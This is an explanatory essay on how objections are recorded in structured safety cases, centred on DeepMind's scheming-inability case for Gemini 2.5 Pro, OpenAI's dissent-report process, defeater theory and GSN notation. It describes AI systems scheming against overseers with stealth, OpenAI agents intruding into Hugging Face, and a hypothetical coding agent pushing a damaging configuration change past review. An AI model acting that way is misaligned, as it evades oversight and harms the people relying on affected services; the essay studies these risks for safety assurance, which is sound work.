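# How disagreement is recorded in structured AI safety arguments

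## What a safety argument is and where parties dispute it

A safety case is an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments with the same structure about other properties, such as security. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and engineers have since written them for military aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, AI companies and government institutes have worked on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

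Readers of a safety case are often unpersuaded by some part of it. They may think the main claim is too broad, or accept a test result but deny that it supports the author's conclusion. Such disagreements are common in engineering, but people don't always record them next to the part of the argument they concern, and those making decisions about the system don't always have to address them.

### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

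A claim is a statement in the argument that can be true or false. The top claim is about the whole system. The author breaks it into sub-claims, and breaks those down further until each is narrow enough for evidence to bear on it directly. Evidence here means something a reader can inspect, such as a test result, an incident record or a published study. An inference step is the move from claims or evidence to the claim they support.

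A safety argument for a lift might have the top claim that the lift is safe for twenty passengers in an office building. Two sub-claims support it: the cable carries twice the full load, and the brake stops the car if the cable snaps. A load test is evidence for the first, and a drop test is evidence for the second. The inference step is that the lift is safe if the cable and brake are both sound. That step fails if the doors can crush someone, however good the two tests were. The top claim is also limited to a particular use and place, so it doesn't cover the same lift carrying freight on a building site.

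Engineers usually draw the result as a tree, in a diagram language such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The subject was scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model had good goals. It supposed that the goals might be bad and argued that the model could not do severe harm anyway, which makes this an "inability" argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, number its claims roughly as follows:

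- C1: the model, in its stated deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.
  - C1.1: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth (C1.1.1) and basic situational awareness (C1.1.2).
  - C1.2: the model lacks top human-level stealth (C1.2.1) or lacks sufficient situational awareness (C1.2.2).

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the setting it operates in. DeepMind offered published literature and its own threat modelling as evidence for C1.1. Its evidence for C1.2 was the results of evaluations on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real tasks.

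Write H for "the model causes severe harm", S for "it has the stealth" and A for "it has the awareness". The argument is then:

H → (S ∧ A)
¬S ∨ ¬A
therefore ¬H

The deduction is valid because if harm needs both abilities and one is missing, there is no harm. A critic therefore has to dispute one of the two premises, something that supports them, or the meaning of their terms.

The form also made DeepMind's task easier, because it had to show only that the model lacked one of the two abilities. But this works only if severe harm requires both, as C1.1 claims. Suppose a model could do severe harm with stealth alone because someone had put the relevant facts about its situation into its prompt. Evidence that it lacks situational awareness would then give very little reason to think it couldn't do such harm. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommended arguing that the model lacks both abilities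 (¬S ∧ ¬A). That is harder to show, but it reaches the same conclusion from a much weaker first premise, that harm requires at least one of the two.

The stealth half of C1.1 rests on a comparison with employees. According to DeepMind, ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. An AI system under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. C1.2.1 rests on the claims that the proxy tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require and that the model does poorly on them compared with a human baseline.

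### How frontier AI came to use such arguments

Two 2024 papers did the most to bring safety cases into AI. Clymer and colleagues proposed them as a way to show that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe. In October, Buhl and colleagues adopted a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and pointed to the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. They also noted that it was still unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and its researchers later published sketches and templates. Anthropic and DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks.

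Companies then published some of their safety arguments in prose rather than as diagrams with numbered claims. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, assess the risk from its models and serve much the same purpose as a safety case. The first was a pilot on sabotage risk in the summer of 2025. The evaluation organisation METR has published reviews of that report and of a later one on Claude Opus 4.6.

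On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

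OpenAI's guidelines call for documentation covering three layers of safety, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The layers are training the model to be aligned, containing it in a sandbox, and monitoring it as it runs. Someone other than the document's author then writes a "dissent report", which looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies get access to the document, and auditors get enough access to verify its contents. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing every affected run. OpenAI was still putting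 these rules into practice when it published them. By November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety and law at the University of York, argued in March 2026 that work on frontier AI had adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Buhl and Clymer had both justified using safety cases for frontier AI by pointing to their record in dangerous industries. The York group replied that this record is a reason for confidence only if the methods behind it are adopted too.

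Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In aerospace, a safety case starts when development starts and continues until the aircraft is retired. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout that process, not because test flights succeeded. AI developers tend to start the safety case after finishing a model, when they test it for dangerous abilities and argue from what the tests failed to find. Feakins and colleagues also found faults in how the cases are constructed. In one published diagram, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in DeepMind's safety case.

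As a remedy, they propose starting from a list of hazards, assessing and reducing the risk of each, and reporting that work in the safety case. Their worked example does this for the dangers of a model that only appears to be aligned and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes controls during development, during deployment and afterwards.

The complaint about timing seems right, at least for DeepMind's case, which relies on tests of a finished model. But the critique would have full force only if AI researchers had carried over none of the relevant methods, and Feakins and colleagues report that every paper they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. The remaining question is how much AI researchers have carried over. Feakins and colleagues also grant that many quantitative techniques may not work well on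 systems this uncertain, and that AI lacks the settled standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

OpenAI's guidelines, which came six months later, partly address the complaint about timing by calling for the argument before a training run continues. The two sides still disagree about rigour. OpenAI attributes the shortfall in rigour to the nature of the technology, whereas Feakins and colleagues had already considered AI's novelty as an excuse and held that the established lessons still apply.

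Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a different objection. Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues treat this as similar to their own worry about "paper safety", where a safety case is just a rubber stamp. But by their own description, Greenblatt doubts that safety cases are useful at all, while they want developers to do them properly.

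One criticism from Feakins and colleagues concerns how to record disagreement. Clymer and colleagues had suggested that evaluators read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have examined and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But Barrett and colleagues, following established guidance on reviewing CAE arguments, wrote three similar arguments against DeepMind's case and found them useful. Safety engineers therefore have no single view on using such arguments that the AI field could adopt.

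### Who reads the argument, and what each reader needs

The developer both writes and uses the safety case. It needs the case to support a decision to train a model further or to release it, and to show its own staff where the danger lies. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the organisation itself write the case and take responsibility for it, within a culture that does not punish people for challenging the case.

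Internal reviewers work for the developer but did not write the argument. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommended safeguards, senior leadership approved or rejected the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw the result. These reviewers need to know which decision the argument is meant to support, and they need to see the argument while changes are still possible.

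Outside reviewers start with less information. In *A review of investigating the consequences of accidentally…*, a member of Redwood Research describes their job as holding companies to account on whether their evidence is adequate for their claims about risk. To do this, a reviewer needs definitions, a description of the system and its surroundings, and access to the evidence. Barrett and colleagues had trouble with the first two. DeepMind's case was for "internal deployment", and they could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The same argument about oversight might be adequate for DeepMind but wholly inadequate for all of Google.

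A regulator needs to connect the argument to a legal duty. In some industries the duty is to produce a safety case, as under Britain's offshore installations regulations of 1992. The link is less direct for frontier AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) ties the company's risk assessments to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around oversight. A regulator reading such a document will want to know whether it covers the risks the law names, which an engineer inside the company may never need to ask.

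### What the parties disagree about

Many disputes concern the wording or scope of a claim. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the surrounding text argues only that it could not cause severe harm *by scheming* in an internal deployment. Two readers can accept every test result and still disagree about whether the case succeeds, because they are judging different claims. More testing will not resolve this disagreement, so DeepMind would need to either narrow the top claim or add arguments to cover the rest of it.

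Disputes over evidence are more familiar. DeepMind cited "expert consensus" for the claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, and named two works in support. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the cited literature and concluded that it showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. In their view, it did not show that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm, or that experts agree on such a minimum.

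Sometimes the parties agree on the evidence but dispute the inference drawn from it. DeepMind mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself. A model deployed inside a company also has tools, memory and software that links its actions together, and these may supply some of the stealth that the model lacks alone. Barrett and colleagues therefore judged that the same results give moderate support to the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth where it would be deployed.

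A safety argument can also omit a way for harm to occur, even if each of its parts is sound. Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes a configuration and submits the change with a plausible summary, the automated checks pass, and a reviewer approves it. Under normal variation in load, the new settings cause cascading failures across Google Cloud, which take down payment processors, airlines and hospitals. Stealth and situational awareness might make this more likely, but neither is necessary, so the harm could happen even if DeepMind's tests are right about the model. This kind of objection is hard to find by reading the argument closely because it concerns something the argument leaves out.

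Finally, parties dispute how much risk is acceptable, and they can do so even when they agree on the probability of severe harm. DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own argument but maintained that the case would still hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean that DeepMind had judged the remaining risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of how large those risks were and no explanation of why anyone should accept them.

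A dispute of this last sort can arise over how a term is defined. DeepMind's safety case never defined "severe harm", and the company wrote in another paper that it is up to society, not DeepMind, to decide whether a particular harm is severe. The reviewers needed a definition to proceed, so they counted a harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above a billion dollars, more than a hundred deaths, or thousands of casualties. The definition determines which disasters the argument has to rule out, and a company and the public might well want different definitions.

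### Recording, resolving and deciding

"Addressing" a disagreement can mean recording it, resolving it, or deciding what to do. Recording a dispute means writing down who objects to which part of the argument and why, where later readers will find it. Resolving it means that the objection no longer stands, because the developer has supplied new evidence or narrowed the claim, or because the objector turned out to be mistaken and withdrew. Deciding means choosing whether to train, deploy or stop. Often this choice can't wait until the dispute is resolved, and waiting is itself a choice with drawbacks.

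Under OpenAI's guidelines, one person records objections in a dissent report, the training team tries to resolve them, and the senior leaders decide. As Bu describes the procedure, the training team has to respond to the report but doesn't have to convince the person who wrote it. A run could therefore go ahead over that person's objections, as long as no leader vetoed it.

DeepMind's safety case records objections to its own argument, including that human reviewers may oversee AI systems less closely than they oversee colleagues when there is a large volume of AI-written code to review. Engineers call an objection a defeater when it is recorded as an element of the argument and attached to the part it attacks. DeepMind left several defeaters unresolved, and Barrett and colleagues could not establish what decision, if any, had depended on them. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the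 safety case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so Barrett and colleagues were unsure whether the case had supported a deployment or was a piece of research.

OpenAI faced the third task in August 2026, after its agents' intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early signs that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs and evaluations, checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI delayed the large run while its safety was still an open question, and said what kind of evidence it was waiting for.

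## Kinds of objection, and building confidence by removing doubts

An objection can attack a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference step between them. Safety engineers took this classification from work on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. If you know only that Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety can fly, but you have reason to drop that conclusion if you learn that Tweety is a penguin. In a valid deductive argument, by contrast, if the premises are true, nothing you learn later can make the conclusion false.

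Most safety arguments are defeasible. DeepMind's argument about scheming was deductive only at the top: a model that does badly on every stealth test could still turn out to be stealthy in deployment. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write such an argument as:

if E then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

Here E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The list ends in dots because nobody can be sure they have found every exception.

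### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. In *Justification and Defeat*, he defines a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference without giving a reason to think the conclusion is false. Goodenough and colleagues add a third kind from work by Henry Prakken, the undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence. They illustrate all three with an argument, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

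- Rebutting: Harry has renounced his British citizenship. The claim is false, wherever he was born.
- Undercutting: when Harry was born, both his parents were foreigners who were not legally settled in Bermuda. A child of such parents does not become British by birth alone. Harry may have become a citizen later by another route, but his birthplace no longer shows that he is one.
- Undermining: Harry was actually born in London. The evidence is false, though he may well be British anyway.

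A defender of the claim needs a different reply to each objection. A Bermudan birth certificate would answer the objection that Harry was born in London. It would not answer the objection about his parents' status, which applies even if he was born in Bermuda. For that, the defender would need separate evidence, such as a record of Harry's naturalisation. If the objection is that Harry renounced his citizenship, the defender has to show that he didn't, or retreat to the claim that he used to be a citizen.

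Engineers can waste a lot of work by answering an objection with the wrong kind of reply. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, considers the claim that a system is acceptably reliable, supported by static analysis, which checks code for errors without running it. If a reviewer objects that the tool did not check all the code, the developer can run it on the rest. But static analysis does not detect timing errors or mistakes in the specification, so running the tool again would not answer an objection about those. If someone has evidence that the system fails, the developer can fix the system, restrict the claim to conditions in which it works, or show that the reported failure was not a failure. Otherwise the developer has to accept lower confidence in the claim.

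Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein define "rebutting" more narrowly than Pollock does. Pollock counts any reason to deny the conclusion, whereas they require that the claim be false if the defeater is true. A report that a similar system has failed would rebut a claim of safety in Pollock's sense but not in theirs. Their three types therefore have no obvious place for an objection like this, which makes a claim less likely without disproving it.

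An objection's type can also depend on how the author worded the evidence. For example, Barrett and colleagues object to DeepMind's "expert consensus" on situational awareness. Their objection undermines the evidence if the evidence is the consensus itself, but if the evidence is the two works DeepMind cited, whose contents nobody disputes, it undercuts the step from those works to the claim. Recording exactly which sentence an objection attacks is therefore safer than recording only its type.

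### Removing doubts one at a time

In eliminative argumentation, safety case writers look for reasons to doubt each claim and then try to remove them. The more doubts they find and remove, the more confidence the claim deserves. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 dismissed supporting a general rule by listing cases that fit it. Bacon thought that support for a rule should grow with the number of relevant circumstances in which it has been shown to hold.

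Engineers adopted the method largely to counter confirmation bias. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to notice the evidence that it is. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

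In their short 2013 paper *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply the method to the keypad of a medical device. Users who misread the keys may enter the wrong settings, so one claim in the safety case is that the keypad markings are unambiguous. The first step is to ask what would show this claim to be false. *Eliminative Induction* gives two possibilities: experts might find ambiguous markings when they examine the design, or users might make errors because they misread the keys.

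Next they attach evidence against each doubt. An expert review found no ambiguities, and the usage logs contain no user errors. An ordinary safety case might stop there. In eliminative argumentation, the author now has to doubt the evidence, and the inference from it, in the same way. The experts may have reviewed an old design, for example, or the logs may cover too few users. The result is a tree:

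- Claim: the keypad markings are unambiguous.
  - Rebutting doubt: experts would find ambiguities in the design. Evidence against it: a review that found none.
    - Undermining: the experts reviewed a design that is not the current one. Removed.
    - Undercutting: the review process was deficient. Removed, because the reviewers followed accepted practice for such reviews.
  - Rebutting doubt: users have made errors because they misread the markings. Evidence against it: logs that show no user errors.
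    - Undermining: the logs are inaccurate. Removed.
    - Undercutting: there were too few trials to bring out every ambiguity. Removed.
    - Undercutting: the users were not typical. Open.
    - Undercutting: the conditions of use were not typical. Open.

Doubts could be raised indefinitely. One might doubt that the reviewers followed accepted practice, or that accepted practice is any good. Goodenough and colleagues stop when they judge a claim obvious enough that no further doubt is credible. They mark this point in the diagram, so a reader who disagrees can continue the argument from there.

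Under this method, a successful test adds to confidence only if it removes a particular doubt. A developer may pass a thousand tests that all remove the same doubt.

### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and colleagues summarise such a tree with a measure they call Baconian probability. If the author has identified n doubts and removed i of them, confidence in the claim is i|n, which they read as "i out of n".

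The keypad tree contains eight doubts, but only the six at the ends of its branches count, because more specific doubts have replaced the two above them. For instance, if the review was competent and covered the current design, no doubt remains about experts finding ambiguities. The authors have removed four of the six doubts, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. They care less about the total than about the two doubts that remain, because someone can now decide whether it is worth testing the keypad on different users and in different conditions.

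The count for a higher claim includes all the doubts beneath it. Suppose that two sub-claims have confidence i|m and j|n, and that the step from them to the main claim has p doubts of its own, of which the author has removed k. If the sub-claims share no doubts, confidence in the main claim is:

(i + j + k) | (m + n + p)

If they do share some, the author counts each shared doubt once.

Despite the name, i|n is not a probability in the usual sense. 0|6 means only that nobody has removed any of the six doubts yet, whereas a probability of zero means that the claim is certainly false. 6|6 doesn't make the claim certain either, since there may be doubts that nobody has thought of. i|n also can't be simplified like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves one.

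An example in the 2012 report shows how far the two measures can differ. A program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. Suppose each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error. Before any testing, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. One successful test then runs three of the four blocks. The probability rises to 0.999, because only one block could still contain such an error, and the count goes from 0|4 to 3|4.

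Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count because it shows why the test should make us more confident. That seems fair, but someone deciding whether to use the program would also want to know that it was very probably sound to begin with, and the count leaves this out. If the probability matters, they say, the author can include it in the claim, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then count the doubts about that claim.

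### What engineers found when they used it

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system certified under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, describes how the company changed its safety cases. Between 2010 and 2016, it prepared six for the product, each in two versions. Auditors got a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation and were satisfied every time. The company's own safety engineers got a Bayesian belief network, a model that calculates confidence in the conclusion from estimated probabilities.

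For the 2018 certification of the same product, the company dropped the network and added eliminative argumentation to the diagram. Its engineers found more than twenty problems they had previously missed. They fixed some immediately. Others needed changes to the company's processes and led to thirteen "concession requests" to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, the company admits that it does not fully comply with part of the standard and sets out a plan to fix this.

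One of the problems concerned code review, where a programmer who submitted a change also had to publish static analysis results. In earlier years the safety engineers had asked whether people followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and a check of some randomly chosen reviews was consistent with that. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when people had *not* followed it. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the author did not always publish new results with the next version. This had worried them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

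The engineers also discovered that the company did not always send customers its safety-related bug reports on schedule. They could not remove a doubt about their fault injection tests, in which they deliberately cause errors to see how the system responds. The injected errors were not representative of those that occur at random in real use. The company has since worked to make the tests more realistic.

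This is the best evidence for the method, but it is a company employee's account of a single product. Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found every problem the paper describes, although they hadn't in six previous safety cases. Hobbs credits the way the engineers phrased their questions, and a company could ask for counterexamples without drawing a tree of doubts. The results don't support the i|n count either, because BlackBerry QNX did not use numbers.

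Diemert and colleagues, who include Goodenough and Weinstock, don't use the count either. Their method allows for evidence that arrives over time and varies in quality. For each doubt, the safety case's author writes down in advance how much confidence each combination of evidence would give that the doubt is resolved, on a scale of unknown, low, moderate and high. In the paper's small example, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it doesn't, and adding a formal proof would give high confidence. The author can publish the case without the proof, and readers can see how much confidence the proof would add.

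They then try this on part of an argument about air traffic control, drawing on Raytheon Canada's safety case for a system it delivered to Nav Canada, the country's air navigation service. Each aircraft has an identifying code. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software might show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. An aircraft entering the airspace could have a code already in use there, so the argument has to show that the system detects duplicates quickly.

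The evidence for this includes simulations, but Diemert and colleagues doubt that these covered a wide enough range of conditions. The simulation scripts came from real operations, which gives only low confidence that they did. An analysis showing that the scripts covered the known hazardous scenarios would raise that confidence to high, but no such analysis was available. Diemert and colleagues carry the low confidence up the tree and conclude that they cannot be highly confident of having resolved the original doubt about duplicate codes.

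A count would have shown one more open doubt, but not how much it mattered. But the levels are matters of engineering judgement, and the authors say they are still working on how to combine them. The method's proponents also wrote the air traffic fragment as an illustration, so it shows that the method can be applied, not that it works better than other methods.

### What is wrong with counting

Graydon, a researcher at NASA, objects that doubts differ in importance. Suppose an author claims that some software meets a safety requirement and cites a report of test results as evidence. One doubt is that the testers used the wrong version of the software. Another is that random bit flips in memory corrupted the report while someone was writing it. Removing either doubt alone scores 1|2, but removing the doubt about the wrong version does far more to support the claim.

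The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, from whom Goodenough and colleagues took the measure, had avoided this problem. Cohen was thinking of scientific hypotheses, such as that bees can tell colours apart. A scientist might test whether bees returning to food are guided by its shape or smell rather than its colour. In Cohen's scheme, scientists put such tests in order, starting with the circumstance most likely to prove hypotheses of that kind wrong, and each test includes all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that has passed test 3 has therefore also passed tests 1 and 2, and is better supported than one that has passed only those two, though nobody can say by how much. Cohen's i|n gives a position in a ranking, so adding positions together or comparing them between fields makes no sense. Goodenough and colleagues kept the notation but dropped the ordering, so an argument can score higher than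 another and still be weaker. Graydon recommended giving their measure a different name and warning readers that nobody had yet shown it to be valid.

Goodenough and colleagues had seen this problem. In 2012 they wrote that the numbers should reflect the likelihood or importance of each doubt, but left this for a later report. In a 2013 workshop paper that Graydon quotes, they argued that weights were not essential, because developers would not list trivial doubts to take credit for removing them, just as they don't pad a safety case with absurdly unlikely hazards. This argument addresses the bit flips, but not doubts that all belong on the list and differ in importance, which must be the usual situation.

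*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that no one has yet defined how much confidence increases when a doubt is resolved. *Certus* (2025) introduces a language for assessing confidence that treats each defeater's credibility as a matter of degree instead of counting defeaters. The more credible a defeater is, the more it lowers confidence in the claim above it, but someone still has to judge how credible it is.

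Doubts that nobody has listed don't affect the count. An author who thinks of three doubts and removes them all scores 3|3, while a more careful author who thinks of ten and removes nine scores 9|10 and appears to have the weaker case. Goodenough and colleagues reply that people can only work with the doubts they have identified, and that the same is true of lists of hazards. They admit that most people are disturbed at first that there can always be more. Diemert and colleagues add that the claim that all doubts have been identified needs its own argument, for instance that experienced people searched by a systematic method. They accept that some doubt will remain even then. This is a reasonable answer, but it means a reader can't interpret n without knowing who looked for doubts and how.

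The total also depends on how the author divides the doubts up. The four-block program above has two possible paths, and the single test follows one of them. With the same evidence, an author who argues path by path scores 1|2, while one who argues block by block scores 3|4. An author could also make the score look better by splitting the doubts already removed into smaller ones. Goodenough and colleagues reply that nobody should compare such scores, and that readers should look at the doubts still open, of which there is one in both cases.

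Counting only the open doubts prevents this kind of padding, but a developer can also merge open doubts. In the keypad tree, "the users were not typical" and "the conditions of use were not typical" could become "the trials were not typical". The score then improves from 4|6 to 4|5, and the number of open doubts falls from two to one, although nobody has learned anything new. According to Graydon, the authors assume that developers will not choose the scope of their doubts to mislead.

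Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, do not assume this. They use the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters to make a case look robust. They propose a standard form for each defeater, with fields for the reasoning behind it, its severity, its source, the expertise of the people who raised it, and what remains after any remedy. In one example, a drone's sensors sometimes disagree about whether there is an obstacle. The card records that this delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights and gives the severity as moderate to high. A reader learns much more from this than from an increase of one in n.

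The form makes it harder to hide a serious doubt behind several trivial ones, but it can't reveal a defeater that nobody wrote down. Gohar and colleagues accept that the risk of hacking remains, and suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and failure histories, and third-party assessment. They have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet studied how other people use them.

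### When an opponent writes the list

A developer can miss doubts about its own safety case, and an obvious remedy is to have someone else look for them. Goodenough and colleagues let reviewers propose further defeaters, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the task to both the developer's team and internal or external reviewers. That paper uses Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for safety cases, which treats a claim as unsupported until someone has dealt with every defeater against it.

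The argument that nobody would list trivial doubts applies to a developer who wants credit for removing them, but an opponent may want to list as many doubts as possible, particularly ones that are hard to remove. In the keypad example, an opponent could split "the users were not typical" into three doubts, about the users' age, training and eyesight. The score would drop from 4|6 to 4|8, again without anyone learning anything about the keypad. If every defeater must be dealt with before the claim stands, an opponent could also delay a decision by adding more.

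The parties may disagree about i as well. In the keypad tree, following accepted practice is taken to be enough to remove the doubt about the quality of the review. An opponent might disagree, and would score the same tree 3|6. Eliminative argumentation stops where further doubt is no longer credible, but it has no rule for resolving disagreements about where that point is. A single score would hide this disagreement, so a record of the dispute would need to show which doubts each party considers open.

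Outside critics and a developer's own staff also tend to find different problems. Barrett and colleagues, as outsiders, noticed that DeepMind's case left out disasters like their cloud outage, a gap that people who have already accepted the argument's structure are likely to miss. But they could hardly have discovered a gap like BlackBerry QNX's missing static analysis results, which only the programmers knew about. An outside critic is therefore a poor substitute for asking the developer's staff what worries them.

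One way to restrain frivolous objections is to hold the objector to the same standards as the author. Gohar and colleagues want every defeater to include its reasoning, its assumptions and the conditions in which it applies, because otherwise nobody can evaluate or rebut it. They found that several defeaters in the published literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." No evidence could remove a doubt like that, since it doesn't specify what might go wrong.

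Besides listing doubts, an objector can develop a counter-case, a structured argument that aims to refute the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and colleagues, recommends this as another way to find sources of doubt. An objector who does this has to make claims and support them with evidence, and the developer can then look for rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters in the counter-case too.

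## Putting an objection into the argument diagram

A developer answering an objection needs to know which part of the safety case it attacks. The objector can show this by adding the objection to the diagram and linking it to that part.

GSN has had standard symbols for objections since May 2021, when the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, published version 3 of the notation. GSN calls a claim a "goal" and draws it as a rectangle. A "solution" is a circle that refers to an item of evidence. A "strategy" is a parallelogram that explains how a set of sub-goals supports the goal above them. "Context" elements hold background information such as definitions.

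### The dialectic extension to GSN

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols for disagreement in a "dialectic extension". An objector uses an ordinary goal to make a claim against the argument (a counter-goal), or an ordinary solution to cite evidence against it (a counter-solution). A dashed arrow with an open head, called "challenges", runs from the objection to whichever element, or link between elements, it attacks. A cross over an element or link marks it as defeated.

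SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects the extension with criticisms of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod crash. GSN already had a "problem" symbol for counter-evidence, but an author could attach it only to a goal. With the new symbols, a reviewer can accept both a goal and the evidence under it and still challenge the link between them.

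SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) gives an example in which a team claims to have identified all the threats to a system. The team held a structured brainstorm and recorded the threats in a register. One objection, recorded as a counter-goal, is that a structured brainstorm is not a good approach. Another, recorded as a counter-solution, is that a threat is missing from the register. The replies, recorded as two more goals, are that standards recommend structured brainstorms and that the missing threat is unrealistic where the system will operate. SCSC treats both objections as defeated. The reply about the missing threat answers the objection directly, but the appeal to standards is weaker, since a recommended method can still be a poor fit for a particular system. A reader might want to know who accepted that appeal, but the cross that marks an objection as defeated doesn't show this.

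SCSC warns that reviewers can easily challenge a piece of evidence when the evidence is sound and the fault lies in how the author used it. Challenging an inference step can also require adding to the diagram. In GSN, several sub-goals that jointly support a goal form a single step, so a reviewer can't challenge just one of the arrows. The reviewer has to challenge the strategy instead, and add one if the author didn't. For example, DeepMind's C1 rests on C1.1 and C1.2 together. If a GSN version had no strategy linking them to C1, a reviewer who accepted both but doubted that they established C1 would have to add a strategy to DeepMind's argument before objecting.

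SCSC and Pollock use "rebut" and "undercut" differently. In SCSC's guidance on the extension, a counter-goal "rebuts" and a counter-solution "undercuts", whatever part of the argument they attack. Evidence that a claim is false would therefore undercut the claim in SCSC's sense but rebut it in Pollock's. SCSC admits that the standard uses these terms inconsistently and plans to fix this in the next version.

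The meaning of a challenge also depends on the procedure a team follows. In the standard's main example, a goal counts as defeated from the moment someone challenges it until the challenge is itself defeated. SCSC also allows a procedure in which a challenge only raises a doubt for the team to consider. Only the first procedure puts a cross on a goal that is still in dispute, so the team has to tell readers which procedure it uses.

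### An objection to DeepMind's argument, in GSN

DeepMind's claim C1.1.1 is that a misaligned model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. One objection is that severe harm has happened without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of Windows computers with a faulty update. The estimated losses ran to billions of dollars, well above the threshold that Barrett and colleagues used for severe harm.

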